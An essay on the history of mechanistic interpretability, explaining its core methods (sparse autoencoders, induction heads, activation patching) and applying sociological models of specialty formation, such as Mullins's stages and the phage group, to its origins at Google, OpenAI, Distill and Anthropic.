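# How Mechanistic Interpretability Grew From Lab Blog Posts Into an Academic Specialty

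## What is mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations its internal parts perform. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of web articles on image recognition by researchers at the company OpenAI. Some of the researchers then moved to another company, Anthropic, and turned to language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now use the name both for a kind of research and for a particular community of researchers. The two meanings cover different papers, so the size and age of the field depend on which meaning a historian uses.

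Mechanistic interpretability exists because engineers design a neural network's training but don't write the procedure the network learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) points out that in almost all cases they don't understand the mechanisms that training produces. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) gave the first explicit definition of the field and compared its task to reverse engineering, in which a programmer tries to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

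### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation. Its *weights* are numbers that training adjusts step by step to improve the outputs, and they normally stay fixed while people use the network. Its *activations* are the intermediate results, which change with the input. A neuron is a unit whose activation is a single number. Researchers treat the activations of a layer of neurons as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

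A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers contain *attention heads*, which copy information from one position to another, and MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer act independently and that every layer adds its result to a shared running total, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed. Their analysis covered only toy transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers.

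### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. For example, an image network might represent that a picture contains a curve, and a language model might represent that a passage is in French. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the network's activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons whose strength varies with the input.

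Researchers would prefer to find one feature per neuron, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these to represent extra features, though they would interfere with one another somewhat. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It cites work in which neurons responded to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

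One of the two common ways to look for features is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict some chosen property, such as whether the current word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

With a probe, the researcher has to name the property in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* removes that requirement. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. For an activation vector *h*, it produces a list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and a dictionary of directions *D*, such that *h* ≈ *Dz*. In the standard version, training minimises

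‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, the other term penalises the total size of the coefficients, and λ sets the balance between them. The features come out without names. People, or other language models, label them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models in this way, though Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

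### Induction heads: an example of a circuit

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that, on the researchers' account, together carry out a particular behaviour. A much-used example explains how a language model continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". It takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position that follows it. Both B positions now carry the information "the token before this one was A".
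2. A head in a later layer, the *induction head*, operates at the final A. It matches the current token against the information that the earlier head has left behind, and so puts its weight on the two B positions. It then copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of B.

The procedure works for any A and B, unlike a memorised table of common word pairs. It needs two layers because the later head depends on the output of the earlier one. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

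In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made a much larger claim for the same circuit. Language models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start, an effect the paper calls in-context learning. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of it. They analysed 34 transformers over the course of training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is causal evidence. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, because it showed that induction heads form in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning suddenly improves. The weights of large models were also too complicated to trace by hand, so the team identified induction heads in them by their behaviour on repeated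 random tokens, not by the underlying circuit.

Later work has filled part of the gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and the models' predictions on artificial token sequences fell to chance. A model with 3 billion weights kept a little of its ability. Switching off the same number of other heads did little or no harm. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text.

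### Activation patching, with numbers

Switching a component off is a blunt test because the component may do several jobs at once. *Activation patching* is more selective. A researcher copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run.

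A common score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching. The patch then restores this fraction of the gap:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%

For this pair of prompts, restoring a single activation recovered most of the model's preference for Paris. This shows that the activation has a causal effect on the model's output, which a probe alone cannot show.

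The number is easy to overinterpret because activation patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the method will not detect a component that handles English or locations in general, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

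The 75% also doesn't show that the component is necessary. To test that, a researcher patches the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and checks whether the right answer disappears. The two directions can give different results. If an answer requires both component A and component B, damaging either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging one has no effect. The second case occurs in real models, where a backup head takes over when a researcher disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

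Patching an earlier component on the same path might also restore 75%, because an activation in a late layer already contains whatever the earlier layers computed from the clean prompt. The percentages for different components therefore need not add up to 100, so the figure also doesn't measure a component's share of the computation. And because the score is a difference between two logits, it can rise even when a patch only damages the model. A patch that disrupted the model until both cities had equal logits would move the score from −1 to 0, which the formula counts as restoring 25% of the gap.

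Results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated an experiment that locates factual recall in the model GPT-2 XL, once by adding random noise to the subject's name and once by swapping in a different subject. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise.

Descriptions of whole circuits tend to assume that an effect measured on its own still holds when another component changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally cannot test this assumption, because it leaves out the combinations that would reveal an interaction. Kadu et al. ran the missing combinations on one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, and the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The assumption held up well there, though they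 treat the result as exploratory.

### Four senses of the label

The mechanistic interpretability community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses in which researchers use the term "mechanistic interpretability".

In the *narrow technical* sense, mechanistic interpretability means research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of its intermediate representations. The work of Olsson and colleagues on small models qualifies, because they intervened on attention heads and measured the result. Studies that only test a model's answers or only find correlations do not qualify. Some researchers want a stricter rule, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. Under that rule, the explanation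 of induction heads would be incomplete unless it also showed how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting B.

The *broad technical* sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. It includes a plain probe for parts of speech, even though that involves no intervention. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) notes that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although it is much older than the label.

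In the *narrow cultural* sense, the label covers any work from the mechanistic interpretability community, so it depends more on who wrote a paper than on its methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to that community if its lead authors entered the field through it or through the associated AI alignment community, whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. For example, attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that Neel Nanda published on a personal website in 2023, counts because Nanda is a leading member of the community. It counts even though it relies on gradients, as do many of the methods for highlighting influential pixels from which Olah had wanted to set the new work apart.

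The *broad cultural* sense covers all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models. LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an input influenced a prediction without examining the model's internals, counts as mechanistic interpretability only in this sense.

Who belongs to the field depends on which definition is used. A 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, known as ROME, used activation patching to locate factual knowledge in a language model and then edited that knowledge. In a guide to the field from the same year, Nanda credited ROME with the technique, but listed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and ROME itself as something else. A purely technical definition could hardly separate the two. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that two groups had already applied patching to neural networks in 2020, which is part of a longer dispute over credit for older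 methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to models of antibody sequences and uses the resulting features to steer what the models generate. Its method qualifies it under the broad technical definition, but whether it meets the narrow cultural one depends on how its authors came into the field.

The field's starting date varies even more with the definition. In the narrow cultural sense, the field begins around 2020, with the web articles that introduced the name. In the narrow technical sense, it goes back at least to 2019, by which time language researchers had found a causal relationship between attention heads and syntax. In the broad technical sense, it is decades older. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, trace its history through a 1986 paper in which Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons can learn interpretable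 features, and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of a small network's internal states as it processed sentences word by word. In the broad cultural sense, the field could date to the 1970s and MYCIN, a rule-based medical program that could explain its own decisions.

Counts of the literature depend just as much on the choice. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Their searches missed relevant papers that did not use the label, as well as work published only on blogs and forums. Searching for the label alone also returned papers about mechanisms in biology and physics.

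From here on, "mechanistic interpretability" has the narrow technical sense by default. However, we also include studies that try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts but have incomplete causal evidence, because a stricter definition would exclude the large-model half of the induction-head work from the field's history. "The mechanistic interpretability community" refers to the people covered by the narrow cultural sense, and "NLP interpretability" refers to the older research community, centred on computational linguistics conferences, that was analysing language models before they arrived.

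## How does a scientific specialty form?

A specialty is a research area with shared problems, its own communication channels and a regular way to train and employ new members. Sociologists started to study how specialties form in the late 1960s. Crane (1989) recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* that much of the impetus came from outside sociology, from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price and from Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. Price invited several researchers, including Diana Crane and Nicholas Mullins, to a small conference in his office at Yale University. They wanted to know whether scientists with a common problem really formed a social group or simply read one another's papers.

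### Mullins's four stages

Mullins found such a group in the early history of molecular biology. The phage group studied bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Its members hoped that something so simple would reveal what genes are and how they work. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, turned the group's history into a general model, and in a book the next year applied it to American sociology. The model follows four kinds of tie between researchers, which Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, lists as follows:

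- communication, meaning serious discussion of current research, whatever the participants' institution, rank or discipline
- co-authorship, in which two scientists report results together
- apprenticeship, in which a teacher trains and sponsors a student
- colleagueship, in which two scientists work in the same laboratory.

In the *normal stage* there are hardly any ties between scientists. A few established scientists see a problem in a similar way, but they may never have spoken to one another. They have other commitments, and no groups of students form around the problem. Before the phage group existed, biochemists, geneticists, structural chemists and X-ray crystallographers were trying to work out the structure and function of large biological molecules, with no particular contact between them.

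In the *network stage*, scientists begin to talk regularly in twos and threes. The combinations keep changing, and few members see themselves as part of a group. Mullins thought that a network forms when like-minded researchers gather around a piece of intellectual work, and that it needs a research breakthrough to develop further. In this case the original pair was Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had turned to biology, and the biologist Salvador Luria. Caltech, where Delbrück later worked, dates the group's origin to their meeting in 1940. In 1943 they showed that bacteria become resistant to phages through mutations that arise by chance rather than in response to the phages.

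Other scientists could build on such results only if they studied the same organisms. Until 1944 most of them used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so findings from different laboratories were almost impossible to compare. Delbrück therefore negotiated a "phage treaty", according to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). Researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Mullins considered it a very important event when the group settled what kind of research to do and how to present it.

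The *cluster stage* begins when researchers start to see themselves as a group. Members and outsiders often give the group a name. Students and colleagues gather around the leading figures at one or a few institutions. A cluster normally has at least three researchers with doctorates and some graduate students. Co-authorship becomes more important, and contacts outside the group narrow.

A shortage of students held back the phage group. From 1940 to 1947 Delbrück taught physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so that he could spend half his time on biology, but he had no biology students and recruited only one person. Mullins argued that Delbrück realised he would not get enough students by the usual route in time to keep up the momentum of his and Luria's discoveries. He started a summer course instead.

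Delbrück first taught the course in 1945, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, and it ran every year for 26 years. It was meant for physicists and biochemists as well as biologists. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on handling large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. According to the National Academies memoir, well over 400 students took the course in total. Delbrück also organised phage meetings, which started with eight people in 1947 and grew to hundreds. In December 1946 he accepted a chair of biology at Caltech, where he could at last recruit his own biology students.

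Turnover among the recruits was high, and even most of the earliest members eventually left phage work. For much of the time, the group still consisted mainly of pairs and trios. It survived because the course and the meetings kept bringing in new people.

A cluster reaches the *specialty stage* when its students succeed in their own right and take the work beyond its original institution. Mullins counts it as a specialty once a regular process trains and recruits people into roles that institutions define as belonging to it. Phage research spread from Caltech to Europe. Elie Wollman came over from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and many of the American group later spent time there. The physicist Jean Weigle took the work home to Geneva. As a specialty grows, its members come to know only part of one another's work and lose the sense of community.

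Mullins thought that a group needed a research programme, a place to train students, an organiser and money to pass through these stages, and that most groups had no effect on the course of science.

### Invisible colleges

Price had described something like Mullins's network stage in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He argued that science had grown too large for anyone to follow all of it, so active researchers in an area formed unofficial groups of up to about a hundred people, small enough for personal contact. He called these groups *invisible colleges*. Their members sent one another drafts long before publication and met on a circuit of research centres and summer schools. In a passage that Harvey quotes, Price wrote that members were loyal to the group and not to the institution that supported them.

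Crane tested the idea using publication records and questionnaires from 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. She concluded that a few highly productive scientists linked otherwise separate groups of collaborators to each other and to other research areas. This openness distinguished an invisible college from what Crane called a *school*, whose members accept a leader's ideas uncritically and reject outside influence. A school that founds its own journal can avoid criticism from referees in other areas.

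Crane also argued that personal contact gives the growth of a research area an S shape. The standard equation for such growth is the logistic

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

where *N* is the number of people or papers so far, *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. Newcomers attract more newcomers, so growth speeds up, and then it slows as *N* approaches *K*. However, when *N* is a tenth of *K*, growth is only 10% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all. A count from a young field therefore can't show whether it is following this curve.

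Even Crane's completed curves were ambiguous. According to Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom objected that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of them just as well. Other critics pointed out that the shape of a curve depends on which publications the observer counts, and a specialty has no natural boundary that determines which ones belong. In 1989, Crane called the model "highly speculative" and the original data very limited, though she thought later studies had mostly supported the book's ideas.

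### Scientific/intellectual movements

Mullins and Price explain how researchers with similar interests find one another, but say less about opponents, who may consider the new work misguided or want the same jobs and funds. The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) make opposition central to their theory in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. They define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme or project "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". The effort is organised and temporary. It is also political, because its success would change who receives attention, money and posts.

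Frickel and Gross offer four propositions, which *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* discusses in turn:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints about the main tendencies of their field. They have more freedom to take the risk. For instance, ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life, began with Harold Garfinkel's opposition to the leading sociologist Talcott Parsons.
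2. It is more likely to succeed when its members have access to key resources, such as jobs, funding, prestige and places to publish.
3. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to sites for recruitment, where members have sustained contact with possible recruits. Laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments can all serve.
4. Its success depends on how well members frame their ideas, so that these resonate with the concerns of people already in the field.

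The phage group's history fits several of these. Rockefeller money supported Delbrück, and the group recruited through its summer course. Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944) presented the gene in terms that appealed to physicists. The National Academies memoir suggests that the book motivated a good part of the recruits from the physical sciences, who until 1953 were about as numerous as those from biology.

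Framing also includes a movement's account of its own past. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on Frickel and Gross's article, lists origin stories among the ways movements gain legitimacy. Historians therefore have reason to check founders' recollections against other records, even when the founders are sincere.

The propositions are hard to test. If the only evidence that an idea resonated is that people adopted it, resonance can't explain the adoption. A fair test would need evidence from before the outcome was known, such as early reviews or audience questions. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* raises a related objection, that the "general theory" mostly lists favourable conditions and gives little detail on how they caused change in particular cases.

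### Kuhn and the problem of hindsight

Mullins presented the four stages as an elaboration of Kuhn's account, but they don't match it well. For Kuhn, normal science is puzzle-solving by a community that already shares a *paradigm*, roughly a set of model achievements and assumptions that determine which problems and solutions count. Mullins's normal stage, however, is a period of scattered work before a community has formed. Harvey compares it to what Kuhn called the pre-paradigm period, and finds Kuhn's puzzle-solving only in Mullins's specialty stage. Mullins also never discusses the anomalies and crises that Kuhn says lead to a revolution.

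Even so, the model's stages can describe how researchers organise themselves. But evidence that a group has reached a given stage is not evidence of a paradigm or a scientific revolution, and it does not show that the group's results are correct.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Harvey objects that the phage group got its name and boundaries only in retrospect, so Mullins was tracing the growth of a group that later observers had picked out because it mattered. Harvey also doubts that the group grew as naturally as a sequence of stages implies. On his account, Delbrück, Leo Szilard and other physicists decided in 1933–34 that the future of their part of physics lay in taking over biology, and one writer on the period called the later promotion of phage work a "plot".

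Judging the phage course only by its successes can exaggerate its importance. The website Blue Skies and Bench Space traces virtually all American lineages in molecular biology back to Delbrück, Luria or Alfred Hershey, the group's other leading figure, so anyone who starts from today's molecular biologists and works backwards will naturally find the course important. About 130 students attended the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is an impressive rate for a summer course, but most of the students may have gone on to something else, and some of the 30 might have entered the field anyway.

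Applying the stages can also lead researchers to overlook other explanations. When Mullins applied them to sociology at the University of Chicago, he treated the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead as instrumental in the group's break-up and its failure to recruit many graduate students in the 1930s. Harvey points out that Mullins mentioned neither the economic depression nor the 1934 retirement of Robert Park, another leading figure there.

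A specialty's boundaries can remain disputed even after it succeeds. In 1968, a working group under the Nobel laureate John Kendrew called the term "molecular biology" unfortunate, partly because many biochemists resented a fashionable label for a subject they felt they had explored first.

Frickel and Gross tried to reduce the bias by including movements that failed. Even so, Frickel is cautious about what individual histories can establish. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he expected case studies to remain essential, but said that they describe a single instance in detail and by design do not produce general knowledge. He added that, by themselves, they reveal relatively little about the wider political and institutional forces that shape movements.

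Frickel wanted comparisons of movements across disciplines and countries, and long-run studies of whether they come in waves, as political protests do. The difficulty was identifying movements systematically, which publication data and automated topic analysis might make easier. The same limit applies to a history of mechanistic interpretability, which can establish what happened and in what order, but not that the order was necessary.

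### When the founders work for a company

These theories mostly assume that specialties form in universities. Mullins's clusters contain graduate students, and Frickel and Gross's movements recruit largely through departments and graduate programmes. *R5* adds that, in their theory, a movement can succeed only if its members eventually get secure academic positions. A specialty could still begin in a company, but some of the usual signs would then be weaker evidence that one had formed, and others would be harder to produce.

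Colleagueship is the easiest tie for a company to create. A manager with a large budget can put ten researchers in one laboratory within months, so an apparent cluster may form before there is much of a network outside the company. The size of that group reflects how much the employer was willing to spend, and is a poor guide to how many independent scientists found the idea attractive. Co-authorship inside the company is also a poor guide, since colleagues may have been told to write together. Joint papers with researchers elsewhere are better evidence of independent interest.

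Apprenticeship is harder for a field founded in companies, since they do not normally award doctorates. The phage group is a useful precedent because Delbrück also lacked students and used a short course to reach people from other institutions. Internships and mentoring schemes could serve the same purpose. But Delbrück soon had a chair at Caltech, so the case doesn't show that a course would have been enough without a university.

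Working for a company also changes how scientists communicate. Price's scientists could put the group before their institution, but a company can forbid its employees to share or even discuss their results. If it lets them publish freely, they can reach readers as quickly as any invisible college, and they don't have to satisfy outside referees when they publish on the company's own website. Publishing this way carries the danger that Crane saw in schools with their own journals.

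The largest difference is that a company researcher can continue despite resistance from the rest of the discipline, for as long as the employer is satisfied. A university researcher whose papers and grant applications keep failing may have to change topic or leave. Growth within the company is therefore weak evidence that a movement has overcome its critics, and a single management decision can end that growth. The evidence is stronger when people whose salaries do not depend on the founding company choose to work on the same problems.

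Mullins's definition of a specialty refers to roles that institutions define, which leaves room for company posts. An *academic* specialty needs more than that, because universities must also train and employ people in it. These are signs that an observer could check at each stage:

| Stage | Observable signs | Phage group | Caution if the founders share an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Separate work on a similar problem; little contact; no student groups | Biochemists, geneticists and crystallographers study large biological molecules separately | Confidential work may hide ties that already exist |
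| Network | Repeated contact in pairs and threes; shared drafts; a striking result; later, a named programme | Delbrück and Luria collaborate from 1940; phage treaty of 1944 | Ties between institutions count for more than ties between colleagues |
| Cluster | A name that outsiders also use; dedicated meetings; several researchers with supervised students in one place | Summer course from 1945; meetings from 1947; Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech | A large team may reflect only the employer's budget |
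| Specialty | Regular training at several institutions; defined posts; former students who train their own | Work spreads to Paris and Geneva; annual meetings draw hundreds | Posts at one company can disappear together |

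## Why did the work begin in company labs and appear on web pages?

The founding group formed around Chris Olah, a Canadian researcher with no university degree. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him in 2021, he dropped out to help defend an acquaintance facing criminal charges, then worked on machine learning independently. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects. Olah recalled in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* that the adults in his life accepted his plans only once he had the money.

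Olah joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, as an intern in 2015. 80,000 Hours says he contributed to DeepDream, pictures that Google researchers made by altering images until a vision network's neurons responded strongly. He also wrote a blog that explained neural networks with careful diagrams. By March 2017 its articles had been read more than two million times, and some university courses used them. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the field's comparison with reverse engineering partly to a 2015 article in which Olah likened neural networks to computer code.

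### A journal for interactive articles

On 20 March 2017 Olah and Shan Carter, a software engineer at Google Brain, launched *Distill*, a web journal for machine learning. In their announcement, *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that no research venue specialised in clear explanations and that traditional venues could not carry interactive diagrams. People who produced such work therefore got little academic credit. Olah had felt this himself and had worried that explaining other people's discoveries was not legitimate research.

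The founders of *Distill* worked for a company, but they wanted academic recognition. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who sat on the journal's steering committee, stressed this at the launch in *Distill: An Interactive, Visual Journal for Machine Learning Research* (2017). The journal had an ISSN, the standard serial number for periodicals, and its articles would appear in Google Scholar, which he expected to help authors get credit. OpenAI, DeepMind and the non-profit YC Research collaborated on the launch, though Carter and Olah described the journal as independent.

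*Distill* used peer review. Its guide for authors describes a worksheet that outside reviewers used to assess each submission. The review took place on GitHub, a site for sharing software, where readers could follow the discussion and raise concerns after publication. The journal could also publish invited material without peer review if it clearly marked that material.

Few researchers could design interactive figures, so Distill's editors coached them, sometimes for 20 to 80 hours per article. *Distill Update 2018* (Distill, 2018) reported 12 papers and more than a million readers. The editors worried that their high standards encouraged authors to hold back results until they were mature, and they wanted a way to publish work at an earlier stage.

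### The Circuits thread

Olah left Google in 2018 to lead OpenAI's interpretability team, and Carter had also moved to OpenAI by March 2020. On 10 March 2020 they and four colleagues published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in *Distill* that ran until April 2021. According to *Zoom In*, Olah first tried to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. Gabriel Goh and then Nick Cammarata extended the work.

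The thread was an attempt to solve the editors' problem with early results. The plan was to go through InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons, neuron by neuron. A single circuit was an unusually small topic for a machine learning paper, so contributors wrote short articles. Experts in neighbouring fields could add criticism, and anyone could join the discussion in an open chat channel.

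*Distill* asked readers to treat the contents of its Circuits thread as "early stage exploratory research". Previous authors in the thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. These rules did not require outside reviewers, so the articles' publication in a peer-reviewed journal is not evidence that they went through its ordinary peer review.

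### The three claims of "Zoom In"

*Zoom In* proposed that researchers study individual neurons and weights as biologists study cells. It made three claims:

1. **Features:** the basic units of a neural network are features, which correspond to directions in its activations, and researchers can understand them.
2. **Circuits:** weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand.
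3. **Universality:** similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

The best evidence for the features claim concerned *curve detectors*, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. The team gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four of them concern what makes a neuron respond:

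- When a computer adjusts an image to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible, the image fills with curves.
- The photographs that activate it most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves activate it at the right angle, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
- When the team rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle took over.

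The other three concern the weights, so they also support the circuits claim. First, each curve detector draws on simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The strong positive weights between two detectors for similar angles form a curve, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up. Detectors for opposite angles inhibit it. Second, later neurons use the curve detectors in sensible ways, for instance to build circle detectors. Third, the team set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

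This was detailed evidence about one family of neurons. The team acknowledged not understanding many of the smaller weights, and could not rule out that something else rarely activated the neurons. For a more complicated circuit, which recognises dog heads, they described separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other and later combine into neurons that respond to both. They did not yet test directly whether editing the weights changed the circuit as predicted, and left that for a later article.

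It also described the main obstacle, which was that a single neuron could respond to several unrelated things. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two neurons each have five unrelated meanings, a single connection between them could represent any of 25 relationships. In one layer the team found a neuron that specifically detected cars, but the next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team called this spreading superposition.

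Universality had the weakest support. The team had seen curve detectors and one other simple type of feature in four families of vision network, but called this evidence anecdotal. The claim mattered for the whole programme because, if it was true, researchers could build a catalogue of features that applied to many networks. Otherwise, they would have to start again with each important model.

### How should researchers judge such work?

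In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also described interpretability as a field without a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense. Researchers disagreed about what to study, which methods to use and how to evaluate results. Many with a deep learning background wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, while others, from human–computer interaction, preferred to test whether explanations helped users.

Olah and colleagues proposed the standards of natural science instead. A researcher would make a claim about a particular network that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how changing its weights would affect the network. But a claim about one circuit covers only a tiny part of what the network does. The team hoped, but had not shown, that researchers could eventually break down claims about a whole model into claims about circuits.

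The essay also addressed some interpretability researchers' fear that others saw their work as too qualitative to be scientific. Olah and colleagues replied that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings showed what they could do. In Frickel and Gross's terms, this was framing, because it presented an unfamiliar kind of work as part of a respected tradition. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss qualitative results, but it does not make the three claims any more likely to be true.

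The framing appealed to at least some people working on AI safety. In a forum post about the essay, Evan Hubinger welcomed its concrete, testable claims as something researchers might build a field on.

### Why "mechanistic"?

Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to separate this work from *saliency maps*, then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. In a photograph of a dog, it might highlight the head. It shows where the important information is, but not how the network uses it. For example, it would not show that the network had separate pathways for heads facing left and right.

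Saliency maps were also losing credibility. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven papers critical of them from 2016 to 2020. Their account of Olah's motive relies on statements he made in 2024, four years after the event, but the wording of *Zoom In* fits it. Its note on author contributions refers to "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights", which a saliency map does not show.

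The contrast made most sense in computer vision. Language model researchers already relied mainly on methods other than saliency maps, so the new label "mechanistic" distinguished Olah's group from them much less clearly.

### From *Distill* to Anthropic's own site

Olah left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic the next year. Dario Amodei, another co-founder and its chief executive, recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the founders made interpretability a central part of the company and focused it on language models.

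The move was less of a whole-team transfer than the usual summary suggests. *Distill* lists nine contributors to the Circuits thread, and the first paper in Anthropic's successor series has 25 authors. Only Olah appears on both lists. But the groups stayed in touch. The Anthropic paper thanks Goh, Cammarata and Chelsea Voss, all contributors to the earlier thread, and *Zoom In* had thanked several of Anthropic's future founders.

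*Distill* paused in July 2021, between the two series. *Distill Hiatus* (2021), the announcement that Olah and Cammarata drafted with two others, described burnt-out volunteers with conflicting duties. Editors coached authors closely and then had to accept or reject their work. They also wrote for the journal, which some critics saw as a kind of corruption, so the team held back several editors' articles that it believed were valuable.

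The editors had also stopped believing in their original plan, because they now thought a journal's name made little difference to whether institutions took unconventional work seriously. The main constraint was the effort and unusual mix of skills that a good interactive article required. One contributor, in a blog post about the *Distill* article *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), advised authors to allow about twice as long as for a conference paper, for both preparation and review.

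The editors now recommended self-publication for most papers. They accepted that peer review could catch errors, filter out weak papers and push competing groups to respond to each other's criticism. But they doubted that journals were the most effective way to get these benefits, and thought reviewers would work harder on a few important or controversial papers.

Anthropic published the first paper of its Transformer Circuits Thread on 22 December 2021. By then Olah's former outlet had closed to new submissions, and he had publicly argued for self-publication. The new series had its own website, with a design and features that owed much to *Distill*. The three formats differed mainly in who controlled publication:

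| | Ordinary *Distill* article | Circuits thread | Transformer Circuits Thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided what appeared | Editors, with outside reviewers | Earlier authors, or an uninvolved editor if they disagreed | Anthropic |
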